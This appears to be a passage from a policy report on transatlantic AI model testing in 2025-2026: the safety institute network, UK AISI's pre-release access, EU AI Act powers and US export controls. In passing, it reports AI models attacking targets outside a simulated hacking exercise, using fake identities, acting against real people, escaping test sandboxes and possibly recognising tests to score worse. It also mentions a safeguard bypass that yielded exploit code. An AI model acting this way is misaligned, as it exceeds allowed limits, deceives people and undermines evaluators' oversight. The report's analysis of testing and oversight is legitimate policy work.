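| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Contributed to the cyber analysis | Led the cyber strand and ran its tests | Contributed to discussions and the cyber analysis | Supplied a cyber benchmark and reviewed French answers |
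| Agents, July 2025 | Did not take part | Led the cyber strand and ran tests | Ran cyber tests and analysed the results | Added tasks and ran its own variations |

As the United States withdrew, the Europeans did more. The AI Office went from giving comments to running tests, though Adan and colleagues class it as an institute that runs tests that others designed. Only Britain and Singapore led part of every exercise. The published reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so the American contribution in February 2025 could have been somewhat larger than it looks, but the United States was clearly absent in July.

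The Greenland dispute cannot have caused the American withdrawal from the joint work, because the American role had already shrunk by February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, and had ended by July, half a year before the dispute peaked. A change in what the US government wanted from its institute is a better explanation, since much of the joint work was about privacy, copyright and fraud, which are not among CAISI's priorities. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because CAISI also stayed out of the cybersecurity strand, which was within its remit and used CAISI's own code. CAISI's teams are small, so a shortage of staff may also have been a reason.

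The Americans' absence did limited harm to Europe. The exercises used models that were already on the market or free to download, and needed no classified knowledge. The other participants lost skilled colleagues and a check on their methods, but they could still run the tests. By contrast, the joint evaluations of Claude and o1 in 2024 had depended on early access to the models, which is much harder to replace.

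According to Adan and colleagues, no further exercise had appeared by October 2026. The Network has continued to meet, and in February 2026 it published a list of recommended practices for automated evaluations, which the United States helped write.

### The new names and what they changed

In 2025 the British institute, the American institute and the Network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain went first, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. It announced that the institute would focus on serious risks such as crime and threats to national security, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The change drew comment because Britain had championed AI safety at its Bletchley Park summit in 2023, as a lawyer at Pinsent Masons observed. But the institute continued to lead the Network's cybersecurity tests after it was renamed.

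The American change went further. In March 2025 NIST told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the US institute CAISI and told it to "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" instead of advancing the science of AI safety. Together with Vance's speech in Paris, these steps convinced many Europeans that the United States was giving up on AI safety.

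The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, which reviews Trump's first year back in office, argues that this impression is wrong. The administration kept some Biden-era rules on how federal agencies use high-risk AI. Its AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and the United States stayed in the Network. Congress passed a law against intimate deepfakes, while California and New York passed laws that make large developers disclose how they manage serious risks. The think tank therefore advises Europeans to talk to American officials about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, privacy or child protection instead of proposing work on "AI safety". It also suggests approaching state governments, including California's emergency services office.

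The later record supports the German Marshall Fund on the testing of dangerous abilities. CAISI was still signing testing agreements with developers in May 2026, so the United States had clearly not lost interest in what frontier models can do. But much of the essay's evidence is about domestic policy, and a country can test its own models thoroughly while sharing less with its allies. Membership of the Network is weak evidence of cooperation, since the United States was still a member when it skipped the exercise. State governments cannot replace federal cooperation on testing. California can discuss disclosure rules with the AI Office, but it has nothing equivalent to CAISI's classified knowledge or testing agreements with developers.

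Better wording may help with some officials, but it would not have prevented the suspension of the Technology Prosperity Deal. The deal's clause on the institutes already included the phrase "secure AI innovation", and Washington suspended the deal over trade.

The Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. Britain took on the new role of coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the role as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement around the world, and mentions no power to direct the other members. Adam Beaumont, then UK AISI's interim director, said the focus would be on helping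 partners develop practical ways of testing advanced AI.

The new name suits the American position because measurement is NIST's job, and an agency can improve measurement without endorsing any regulation. The name also describes the Network's exercises fairly well. Even under the old name, the exercises dealt with prompts, scoring and software, and the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a judgment of whether any model was safe to release.

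NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (13 February 2026) states that CAISI takes part in the Network to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". The announcement credits CAISI with founding the Network and hosting the San Diego meeting, and says the agreed practices reflect many of CAISI's own efforts. It does not mention Britain's role as coordinator.

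Every government pursues its interests in international bodies, and the same statement commits CAISI to sound measurement science. CAISI also boasts of its influence, which suggests it does not want to leave. But because it talks openly of advocacy, other members must now consider whether an American proposal on testing is simply the best method or also favours American companies. They can settle much of this by trying the method themselves, as the three institutes did when their mathematics scores disagreed in 2024. That takes more work than accepting a colleague's advice, and small institutes have the least time for it.

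Britain has also been strengthening its ties with Australia. In May 2026 the two countries signed a memorandum under which UK AISI and a new Australian institute aim to share information on emerging abilities and risks and on how best to test models, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The agreement could be a precaution against losing American cooperation, but it could equally be the natural next step for two countries that had already run cybersecurity tests together. Australia also has no frontier developers whose models it could offer in place of American ones.

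## Access to new models in Britain and the EU

Britain can test new American models only if the developer agrees, while the EU has a legal right to test them. Developers can give Britain access weeks before a launch, but they can withdraw it at any time, on their own initiative or because the US government has asked. The EU's right is harder to take away, but it covers models that companies offer on the EU market, so officials will mostly use it after a model has gone on sale.

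Governments also want models for different purposes. Testers want a model before its launch, when the developer can still change it. Defenders use a model to find flaws in their own software and fix them before an attacker with a similar model finds them. Defenders can manage without pre-release access, but each month they wait gives attackers more time.

Most of the disputes of 2026 concern Anthropic's Mythos models, which interest both groups. Anthropic releases its strongest models in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that they are the same underlying model, but that Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic limits Mythos to approved organisations.

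### Britain's voluntary arrangement

UK AISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. The developer gives the institute a model before launch, the testers report what they find, and the developer decides how to respond. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them.

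When Anthropic announced in 2026 that it considered its first Mythos model too dangerous to release, it allowed only one body outside the United States, UK AISI, to judge the model's safety. The institute published its evaluation within a week. One of the institute's tests is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

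OpenAI's cooperation let the AI Security Institute run a test of GPT-6 Astra that someone with an ordinary paid account could not have run. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examines whether the model, when told to complete a hacking exercise, would also attack targets outside the exercise. OpenAI normally runs filters alongside the model to block such attacks, and they would have stayed on for an ordinary account. The institute tested the model before its public release and with the filters off, so it could see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it. A second AI system simulated everything the model saw, so no real computer was at risk. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models had.

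Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, thought this arrangement was more secure than its voluntary terms suggest. He told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust" because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

### The request to hold models back

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. About a week later, the Financial Times reported the omission and said similar American organisations had received the model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). It was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. British officials told the newspaper they feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies.

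Anthropic gave no reason, but there is a hint in its launch announcement. The company described the model as available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners", so some American organisations were waiting too.

The British government avoided criticising the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that UK AISI still worked closely with developers, "including Anthropic", and had tested GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release the previous week.

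On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the same official giving a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". The official said the United States had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

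A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have Anthropic's model, and the two companies declined to comment. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to the three models launched on 22 September and wrote that Opus 5.5 was the second model Anthropic had kept from the institute within a month.

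The press never established when the White House made the request, so it is not entirely clear whether it led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it did. If so, the White House must have acted by 1 September, more than three weeks before the news broke. This fits the wording of Anthropic's announcement, but it fits less well with OpenAI sharing GPT-6 Astra with the British at about the same time. Perhaps US agencies had already finished with Astra, or the policy may have been less uniform than the official suggested.

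The White House could expect the companies to obey even if it called this a request. In June it had used export controls to block foreigners from using Anthropic's latest models, which gave Anthropic good reason to treat the next request as more than a suggestion.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher, also drawing on the Telegraph, attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and reports that it covered Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The original reports had not named Google DeepMind, so the request may have gone to more companies than the public knew. Neither the administration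 nor the companies commented at first.

### How long the gap lasted

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The interruption was longer when measured by the models UK AISI received, which are set out in the table.

| Model | Date in 2026 | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
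| First Mythos model | Results published in April | Tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | Launched in early September | Tested before release |
| Mythos 5.1 | Launched 1 September | None before launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Launched 22 September | Reportedly none before launch |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Launched 22 September | Reportedly none before launch |
| Mythos 5.2 | Launched by 10 November | Tested, almost certainly before launch |
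| GPT-6.2 Astra | Results published 1 December | Tested with safeguards off |

The best evidence that Anthropic resumed sharing is the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which the company describes the model's tests and risks. Mowshowitz's review of the card, published on 11 November, includes a section on "UK AISI Testing". *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) had reported the model's release a day earlier. The institute could hardly have tested the model and got its findings into the card in a day, so it must have had the model before the release.

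OpenAI has also helped the AI Security Institute test its models. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports running the models against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way to break in. The models' cyber safeguards were disabled, which requires the developer's help. The summary does not date the tests, so they may have taken place after GPT-6.2's release.

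For Anthropic's models, the gap ran from 1 September until some point between 11 October and early November, or 40 to about 70 days. OpenAI's gap was shorter. It began after the tests of GPT-6 Astra and may have affected only the launches of 22 September. It is unclear from reports of the reversal whether UK AISI later tested the models it had missed. It could still have learned something from those tests, but too late to advise the developers before launch.

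Even if Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1 in late August, the AI Security Institute could not have run its most dangerous cyber tests on the model until about a month after the launch. In August the institute disclosed that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, then announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. By then it had tightened the agents' internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. During the pause, it could still have run simulated cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 like those it ran on GPT-6 Astra, as well as tests in other fields such as biology.

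### ENISA's wait for Mythos 5

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 on 10 September 2026, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The access followed months of talks and did not include the model's replacement, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier.

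ENISA has no powers under the AI Act and obtained the model by asking for it. It was therefore in a similar position to UK AISI, but it had less experience of testing models and no record of joint work with the company.

After the three-month delay, ENISA's work came far too late to serve as pre-release testing, because Anthropic had long since decided how to release Mythos 5. The work was still useful for preparing defences, since flaws in old software remain until somebody finds them, and a slightly outdated model can find many of them. ENISA can also learn what attackers will be able to do once models of that strength become common, and warn member states. However, the selected partners had a summer's head start on securing their systems.

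The American export order of June explains some of ENISA's delay, but Britain, also a foreign country, had results on Mythos 5 about two months before ENISA began. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) refers to findings that UK AISI had made by July, when it caught Mythos 5 using fake identities in a cyber test. UK AISI already had an agreement with Anthropic, while ENISA had to negotiate one, so UK AISI may have received the model under that agreement before the export order took effect.

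### What the EU can demand by law

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026, set out what the Commission can require from developers of general-purpose models.

Article 91 lets the Commission ask developers for the documents that the act obliges them to keep, including records of their own tests, and for any other information it needs to check whether they are complying. The Commission must explain the purpose of each request and set a deadline, and it can fine a developer that sends incomplete or misleading answers. It made its first requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them.

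Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can run the tests itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through an API (a connection that lets software send requests to a model and receive its answers) or by other technical means, and it can ask for source code.

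Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell a developer to comply with its obligations or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has uncovered. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it. Before each step, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which may settle the matter without a formal demand.

These powers apply to American companies because the act covers anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it whom the Commission can contact. Testers in Brussels can use an API to send questions to a model that stays on a computer in Oregon.

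Enforcement depends on how much the company values the European market. The Commission cannot send inspectors into a San Francisco office if the developer refuses to let them in. It can fine the company and stop it from selling the model in the EU, which is a serious threat to a firm with many European customers. The threat is much weaker if the company has already decided not to sell the model there.

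The Commission will struggle to argue that a developer has put a model on the EU market if it is available only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was at its launch. But Mythos 5.1 shares an underlying model with Fable 5.1. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in the EU, the AI Office can ask for access to it, and could argue that it needs the looser safeguards of Mythos to measure the risks properly. Anthropic could reply that Mythos is a separate product which it does not offer in Europe. The act's wording allows both arguments.

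A direct conflict with American law would be harder still. If Washington barred a developer from giving foreigners access to a model and the Commission demanded that access, the company would almost certainly obey its own government, and might then withdraw the model from Europe. Fining the company would not give the testers access.

The legal right does not guarantee tests before launch, so it would not have spared Europeans what happened to Britain in September. After launch, though, the Commission can insist on answers, which gives developers a reason to test carefully beforehand. A White House official can end voluntary sharing with a phone call, but can't release a company from its duties under EU law while it sells in Europe.

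### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a model through an API shows how it responds, but little about how the company trained it, what engineers noticed during training, or how it behaved when they used it internally. Outside evaluators often have restricted access and too little time, which makes them more likely to miss a dangerous ability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term.

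Embedded evaluation would give independent outsiders much the same access as employees have to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents, over an extended period. If a model did worse on a hacking test than an earlier version, an evaluator with only API access might conclude that the new model is safer. An embedded evaluator could look at the training records, find that the model had learned to recognise the test, and ask the engineers whether it behaves differently in real use. Embedded evaluators might also see models that the company uses internally and hasn't decided to release.

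The AI Office will hold an online workshop on the idea in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what qualifications these evaluators should have, and how to judge their record when confidentiality agreements cover much of their past work. It also asks whether they should see training data, incident records and logs of how the company uses its own models, and whether they should stay permanently or visit for fixed periods. Other questions concern publication. A developer may have good reason to remove secrets from a report, but it could give the same reason for removing embarrassing findings. The Commission suggests that reports might state what the developer removed and whether the removal affects the conclusions.

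Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year may also become less independent, if they come to see problems as the staff do or hope for a job there. The call mentions rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods.

Hungary has proposed placing EU teams in the laboratories. The AI Office hires only EU nationals, so an American company would presumably be showing its most valuable secrets to foreigners. That would test transatlantic trust more severely than anything Britain has asked for. US export law might also restrict what the company could show them. Articles 91 to 93 do not give the Commission an obvious right to station staff in a developer's office. They mention documents, source code and technical access to a model, so a long stay would probably need the company's agreement.

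The workshop's version avoids some of this, because its evaluators do not have to be officials or Europeans. The AI Office could, for example, accept reports from METR, a testing organisation in Berkeley, or Apollo Research in London. An American evaluator inside an American company would raise fewer questions about foreign access. Europeans would then have to rely on the evaluator's report, and the questions about qualifications, redactions and independence are largely about whether they could trust it.

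### The argument for testing in America first

A model that can break into computers threatens everyone whose software has flaws, so the United States can reasonably want to examine such models built there and repair its own systems before other countries get access. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for this testing in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies. Sharing a model also increases the risk of leaks, and each additional tester is another place where a test could go wrong. UK AISI had such an incident in August, though American developers had suffered similar accidents. In September, Anthropic published a review of four cases in which its models had reached the open internet during tests that should have been closed.

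Putting the United States first need not hurt Britain much. If American agencies finish their review three weeks before the launch, UK AISI can use those three weeks for its own. British users would also benefit if an American software company fixed a program used in both countries.

But Britain's turn may come too late. If Kelly's account is right, the public got Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September, before UK AISI did. Once a model is publicly available, foreign governments and criminals can use it, so keeping it from British testers protects very little. A version without safeguards is more sensitive, but Washington could have asked the companies to delay only that one.

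The argument is stronger for Mythos 5.1, which went to a restricted group of American organisations. They could look for flaws in their own systems while few others had the model. But British defenders had no comparable head start in finding flaws in systems that only Britain uses.

Delaying UK AISI's access may also have made the tests worse. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and argued that the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. The institutes' published staffing supports his claim. A second team often finds what the first missed, as the joint exercises showed when three institutes got different scores from the same model. If only the smaller team tests a model before launch, the developer lacks the larger team's findings when it could most easily act on them.

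Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank in London, thinks Britain should expect more of this, and calls any British strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious". McBride argues that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network that relies on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Some officials in Washington may hold this view, but it overstates the power of UK AISI, which cannot delay a launch. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the reported reversal, the institute denied that it wanted to impose requirements on developers. It also named its American counterpart as a partner, so the two were evidently still cooperating.

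Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, draws the opposite conclusion to McBride. He says an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could do that for models sold in Britain, but it would not cover models that companies don't offer there, and the EU's law has the same gap. Britain could also put less pressure than the EU on companies that refuse testing, because the market it could close to them is smaller.

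### Britain and the EU compared

Britain had tested Mythos 5 by July, while ENISA was still waiting for it. UK AISI's testing record and existing agreement with Anthropic, both of which ENISA lacked, could by themselves explain the delay. Until September the evidence also fitted the idea that developers were mainly afraid of regulators, although ENISA cannot fine anyone under the AI Act.

Mythos 5.1 does not fit the pattern, because neither Britain nor ENISA received it at launch. The cause must have affected both, and the obvious candidate is the White House's policy of testing American models first. That policy also explains why Anthropic's announcement mentioned domestic partners who were still waiting. Concern about European fines would not have given Anthropic a reason to keep the model from other Americans.

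Anger at UK AISI's findings is a less likely motive. The institute had embarrassed Anthropic over Mythos 5 in July, but IBTimes UK notes that the company never linked the two events. The institute had also caught OpenAI's agents misbehaving, but OpenAI still gave it GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic itself later shared Mythos 5.2.

Lost political trust does not explain the reversal well, because the US government changed its position within weeks while its relations with Britain stayed poor. The two governments were still arguing over digital taxes in late October, and they also disagreed about AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told the United Nations in September that Britain would seek common international safety standards, whereas Trump preferred companies to police themselves.

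Trade bargaining is also a doubtful explanation, since nobody reported a British concession in return for access. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain would get software earlier if it regulated online speech less, but Britain regained access without loosening its rules.

The timing fits a concern about security somewhat better. UK AISI announced its new controls on 1 October, ten days before the Telegraph reported the reversal, and Narayan may well have used them as an argument in Washington. However, no American official is on record complaining about the institute's security, so the timing may be a coincidence. US agencies may instead simply have finished reviewing the September models, although the press described a change of policy.

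The episode probably began with American concern about American systems and ended because a British minister persuaded someone in Washington to reverse the decision. It is mildly encouraging that Britain still has enough influence to do this, although it had to ask for the reversal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted. They want it to put more effort into work that needs no early access, such as helping British testing firms and researching ways to trace what AI agents have done.

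## US export controls applied to allies

In June 2026, months before the press reported the White House's request about UK AISI, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off every foreign user from Anthropic's two newest models. Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software or know-how to foreign countries or people. In AI, the United States had previously applied them almost entirely to chips, mainly to keep those chips from China.

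### What the law covers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which in this law means information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item. BIS keeps a list of controlled items and decides country by country which ones need a licence. For example, a chip-making machine may need a licence for export to China but not to Germany.

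BIS can also control items that aren't on the list by privately notifying a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular product or customer. The requirement starts at once, without public consultation. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

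Under US law, giving a foreign national controlled technology or source code inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or green card holders.

Two exemptions protect most academic work. The first covers published information, such as a journal article or a model that anyone can download. The second covers the product of fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics that the researchers intend to publish and have not agreed to keep secret. These exemptions usually cover a university group's unfinished draft, but they do not cover an AI company's secret training method.

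### A German researcher at an American lab

Suppose a researcher in Munich studies how to stop AI models from helping with cyberattacks. She reads a paper that an American lab has posted online. Because the paper is published, she can discuss its contents with the lab's staff without anyone needing an export licence.

She then runs experiments on one of the lab's released models over the internet. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on a server in the United States, and she receives only answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and that it said in 2016 that potential access to technology did not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein (2026),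 in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sees this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use. However, an individual answer could count as controlled technology, for example if it explained how to build an item on the list.

The lab now invites her to San Francisco to test a model that isn't public yet. If she only types prompts and reads answers, the lab probably hasn't released the model to her in the legal sense. But she is trying to draw out dangerous knowledge, and a model may have fewer safeguards before launch. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that testing a model's cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear abilities before launch could release controlled information to the tester.

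If a US lab gives a German national in the United States model weights or source code, it makes a deemed export to Germany. The lab needs a licence only if the item is controlled for Germany, and the Bureau of Industry and Security is not currently enforcing any general control on model weights. Exceptions also allow labs to share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries.

An "is informed" letter can override all this. While the June order was in force, an American lab in Anthropic's position needed a licence before it could let her use the named models, whether she was in Munich or San Francisco. A deemed-export application covers one person and includes her résumé, and the lab must keep her away from the controlled work until BIS decides. If the lab has set aside three weeks for outside testing before a launch, she could wait the full three weeks for a decision.

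### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office, mainly to stop advanced AI chips from reaching China through other countries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Britain and ten EU members were in the top tier and could buy American chips with few restrictions. The other 17 EU members were in the middle tier, which had stricter licensing and limits on the number of chips. Countries in the bottom tier, such as China and Russia, faced strict controls or outright refusal.

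*Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026), a paper from the think tanks CERRE and the Atlantic Council, points out that the middle tier included Poland, Greece, Portugal and the Baltic states, all strong supporters of American security policy. The tiers supposedly reflected how well each country could prevent smuggling. EU leaders objected that the rule would split their single market, where goods and services are supposed to move freely. A university in Warsaw might have struggled to get chips that its research partner in Berlin could simply buy.

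The rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time. It covered the private weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. This could have affected a developer that wanted to send a foreign institute a copy of its model, but not one that let the institute send prompts over the internet.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule had "stifled American innovation" and put little emphasis on relations with Europe. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that BIS does not enforce the entry for model weights.

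Calcara and Meyers, writing two months before the Anthropic order, called the Diffusion Rule probably the lowest point in transatlantic relations on AI. The administration that issued the rule was on much better terms with Europe than its successor, so the breakdown in relations since 2025 can't be the only reason American controls affect allies. Calcara and Meyers find that both administrations consulted allies little.

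They also think American controls now serve three competing purposes: denying technology to adversaries, protecting America's industrial lead, and bargaining with other governments. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China for a 25 percent fee, although he had earlier said Nvidia's best chips were for American firms only. European officials worry that a deal between Washington and Beijing could change their access without giving them a say.

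### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

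The order applied to a bank in Paris, a German student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

#### The reason for the order

Lutnick did not explain the threat. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

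Anthropic called the technique minor and reported that every other model it tried, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But the government lifted the order after Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, so officials evidently thought the problem could be fixed.

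Commerce issued the order even though government institutes had tested the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Commerce acted on the narrower finding from Amazon.

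#### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first lets Commerce require a licence for exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review finds it odd to apply the first to all foreign nationals, most of whom have no connection with the listed countries.

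Commerce also had to treat using a model as receiving it. Its best argument for this is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. But a skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that customers run, and the deemed-export rule still exempts that version. By analogy, the possibility of distillation should not make every conversation with a model an export.

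SC Magazine UK reported that Legion, a legal software start-up, sued the government on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access. The US Commerce Department lifted the order a week later.

#### Who lost access and when it returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of American companies and agencies. The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

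| User | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public, in the US and abroad | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5 |
| American organisations on Lutnick's list | Neither model | Mythos 5 | Both models |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Barred from both | Allowed Mythos 5 | Allowed both |
| ENISA | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5, and Mythos 5 from 10 September |

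Some of the roughly 200 organisations with access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model that the letter did not name, kept that access throughout. The two that confirmed this, Cisco and Dragos, are American, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Anthropic had offered ENISA access shortly before the order, then told the agency it could no longer have it.

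Lutnick made no exception for research or safety testing. A university group halfway through a study of Fable 5 had to stop, and switching to an older model would have made its results inconsistent. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says such restrictions shut out foreign safety institutes, among others. However, UK AISI had done much of its work before the launch and had findings on Mythos 5 by July, so the order probably delayed it by weeks at most. CAISI could still test Fable 5's old and new safeguards during the dispute, and Anthropic reports that CAISI found them extremely strong.

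The order also barred some of the people best placed to repair the model's safeguards. Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a 2023 estimate that Just Security cites. Any of them at Anthropic without citizenship or a green card lost the right to use the model.

To settle the dispute, Anthropic promised US agencies earlier access to important new models, staff to help with their tests, and computing power for their research. It offered foreign institutes nothing comparable. US government testers therefore ended up with better access, while their European partners learned that their own access could end overnight.

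#### Whether distrust of Europe was the cause

The order covered Canadians, Japanese and Australians as well as Europeans, and it treated Britain, which shares intelligence with the US, no better than France. Distrust of Anthropic is a more plausible motive than distrust of Europe. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities.

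Washington's relations with its allies still affected how the episode ended. Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend asking the White House for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. American officials indicated that they were more likely to restore access for everyone than for allies alone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. They could therefore refuse Britain's request without distrusting Britain, because they did not consider an alliance enough reason to grant it.

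### Deciding who may use new models

The administration kept influence over access after it lifted the controls. On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen the members of their own security programmes, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, explains that the government now had to approve the member lists under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

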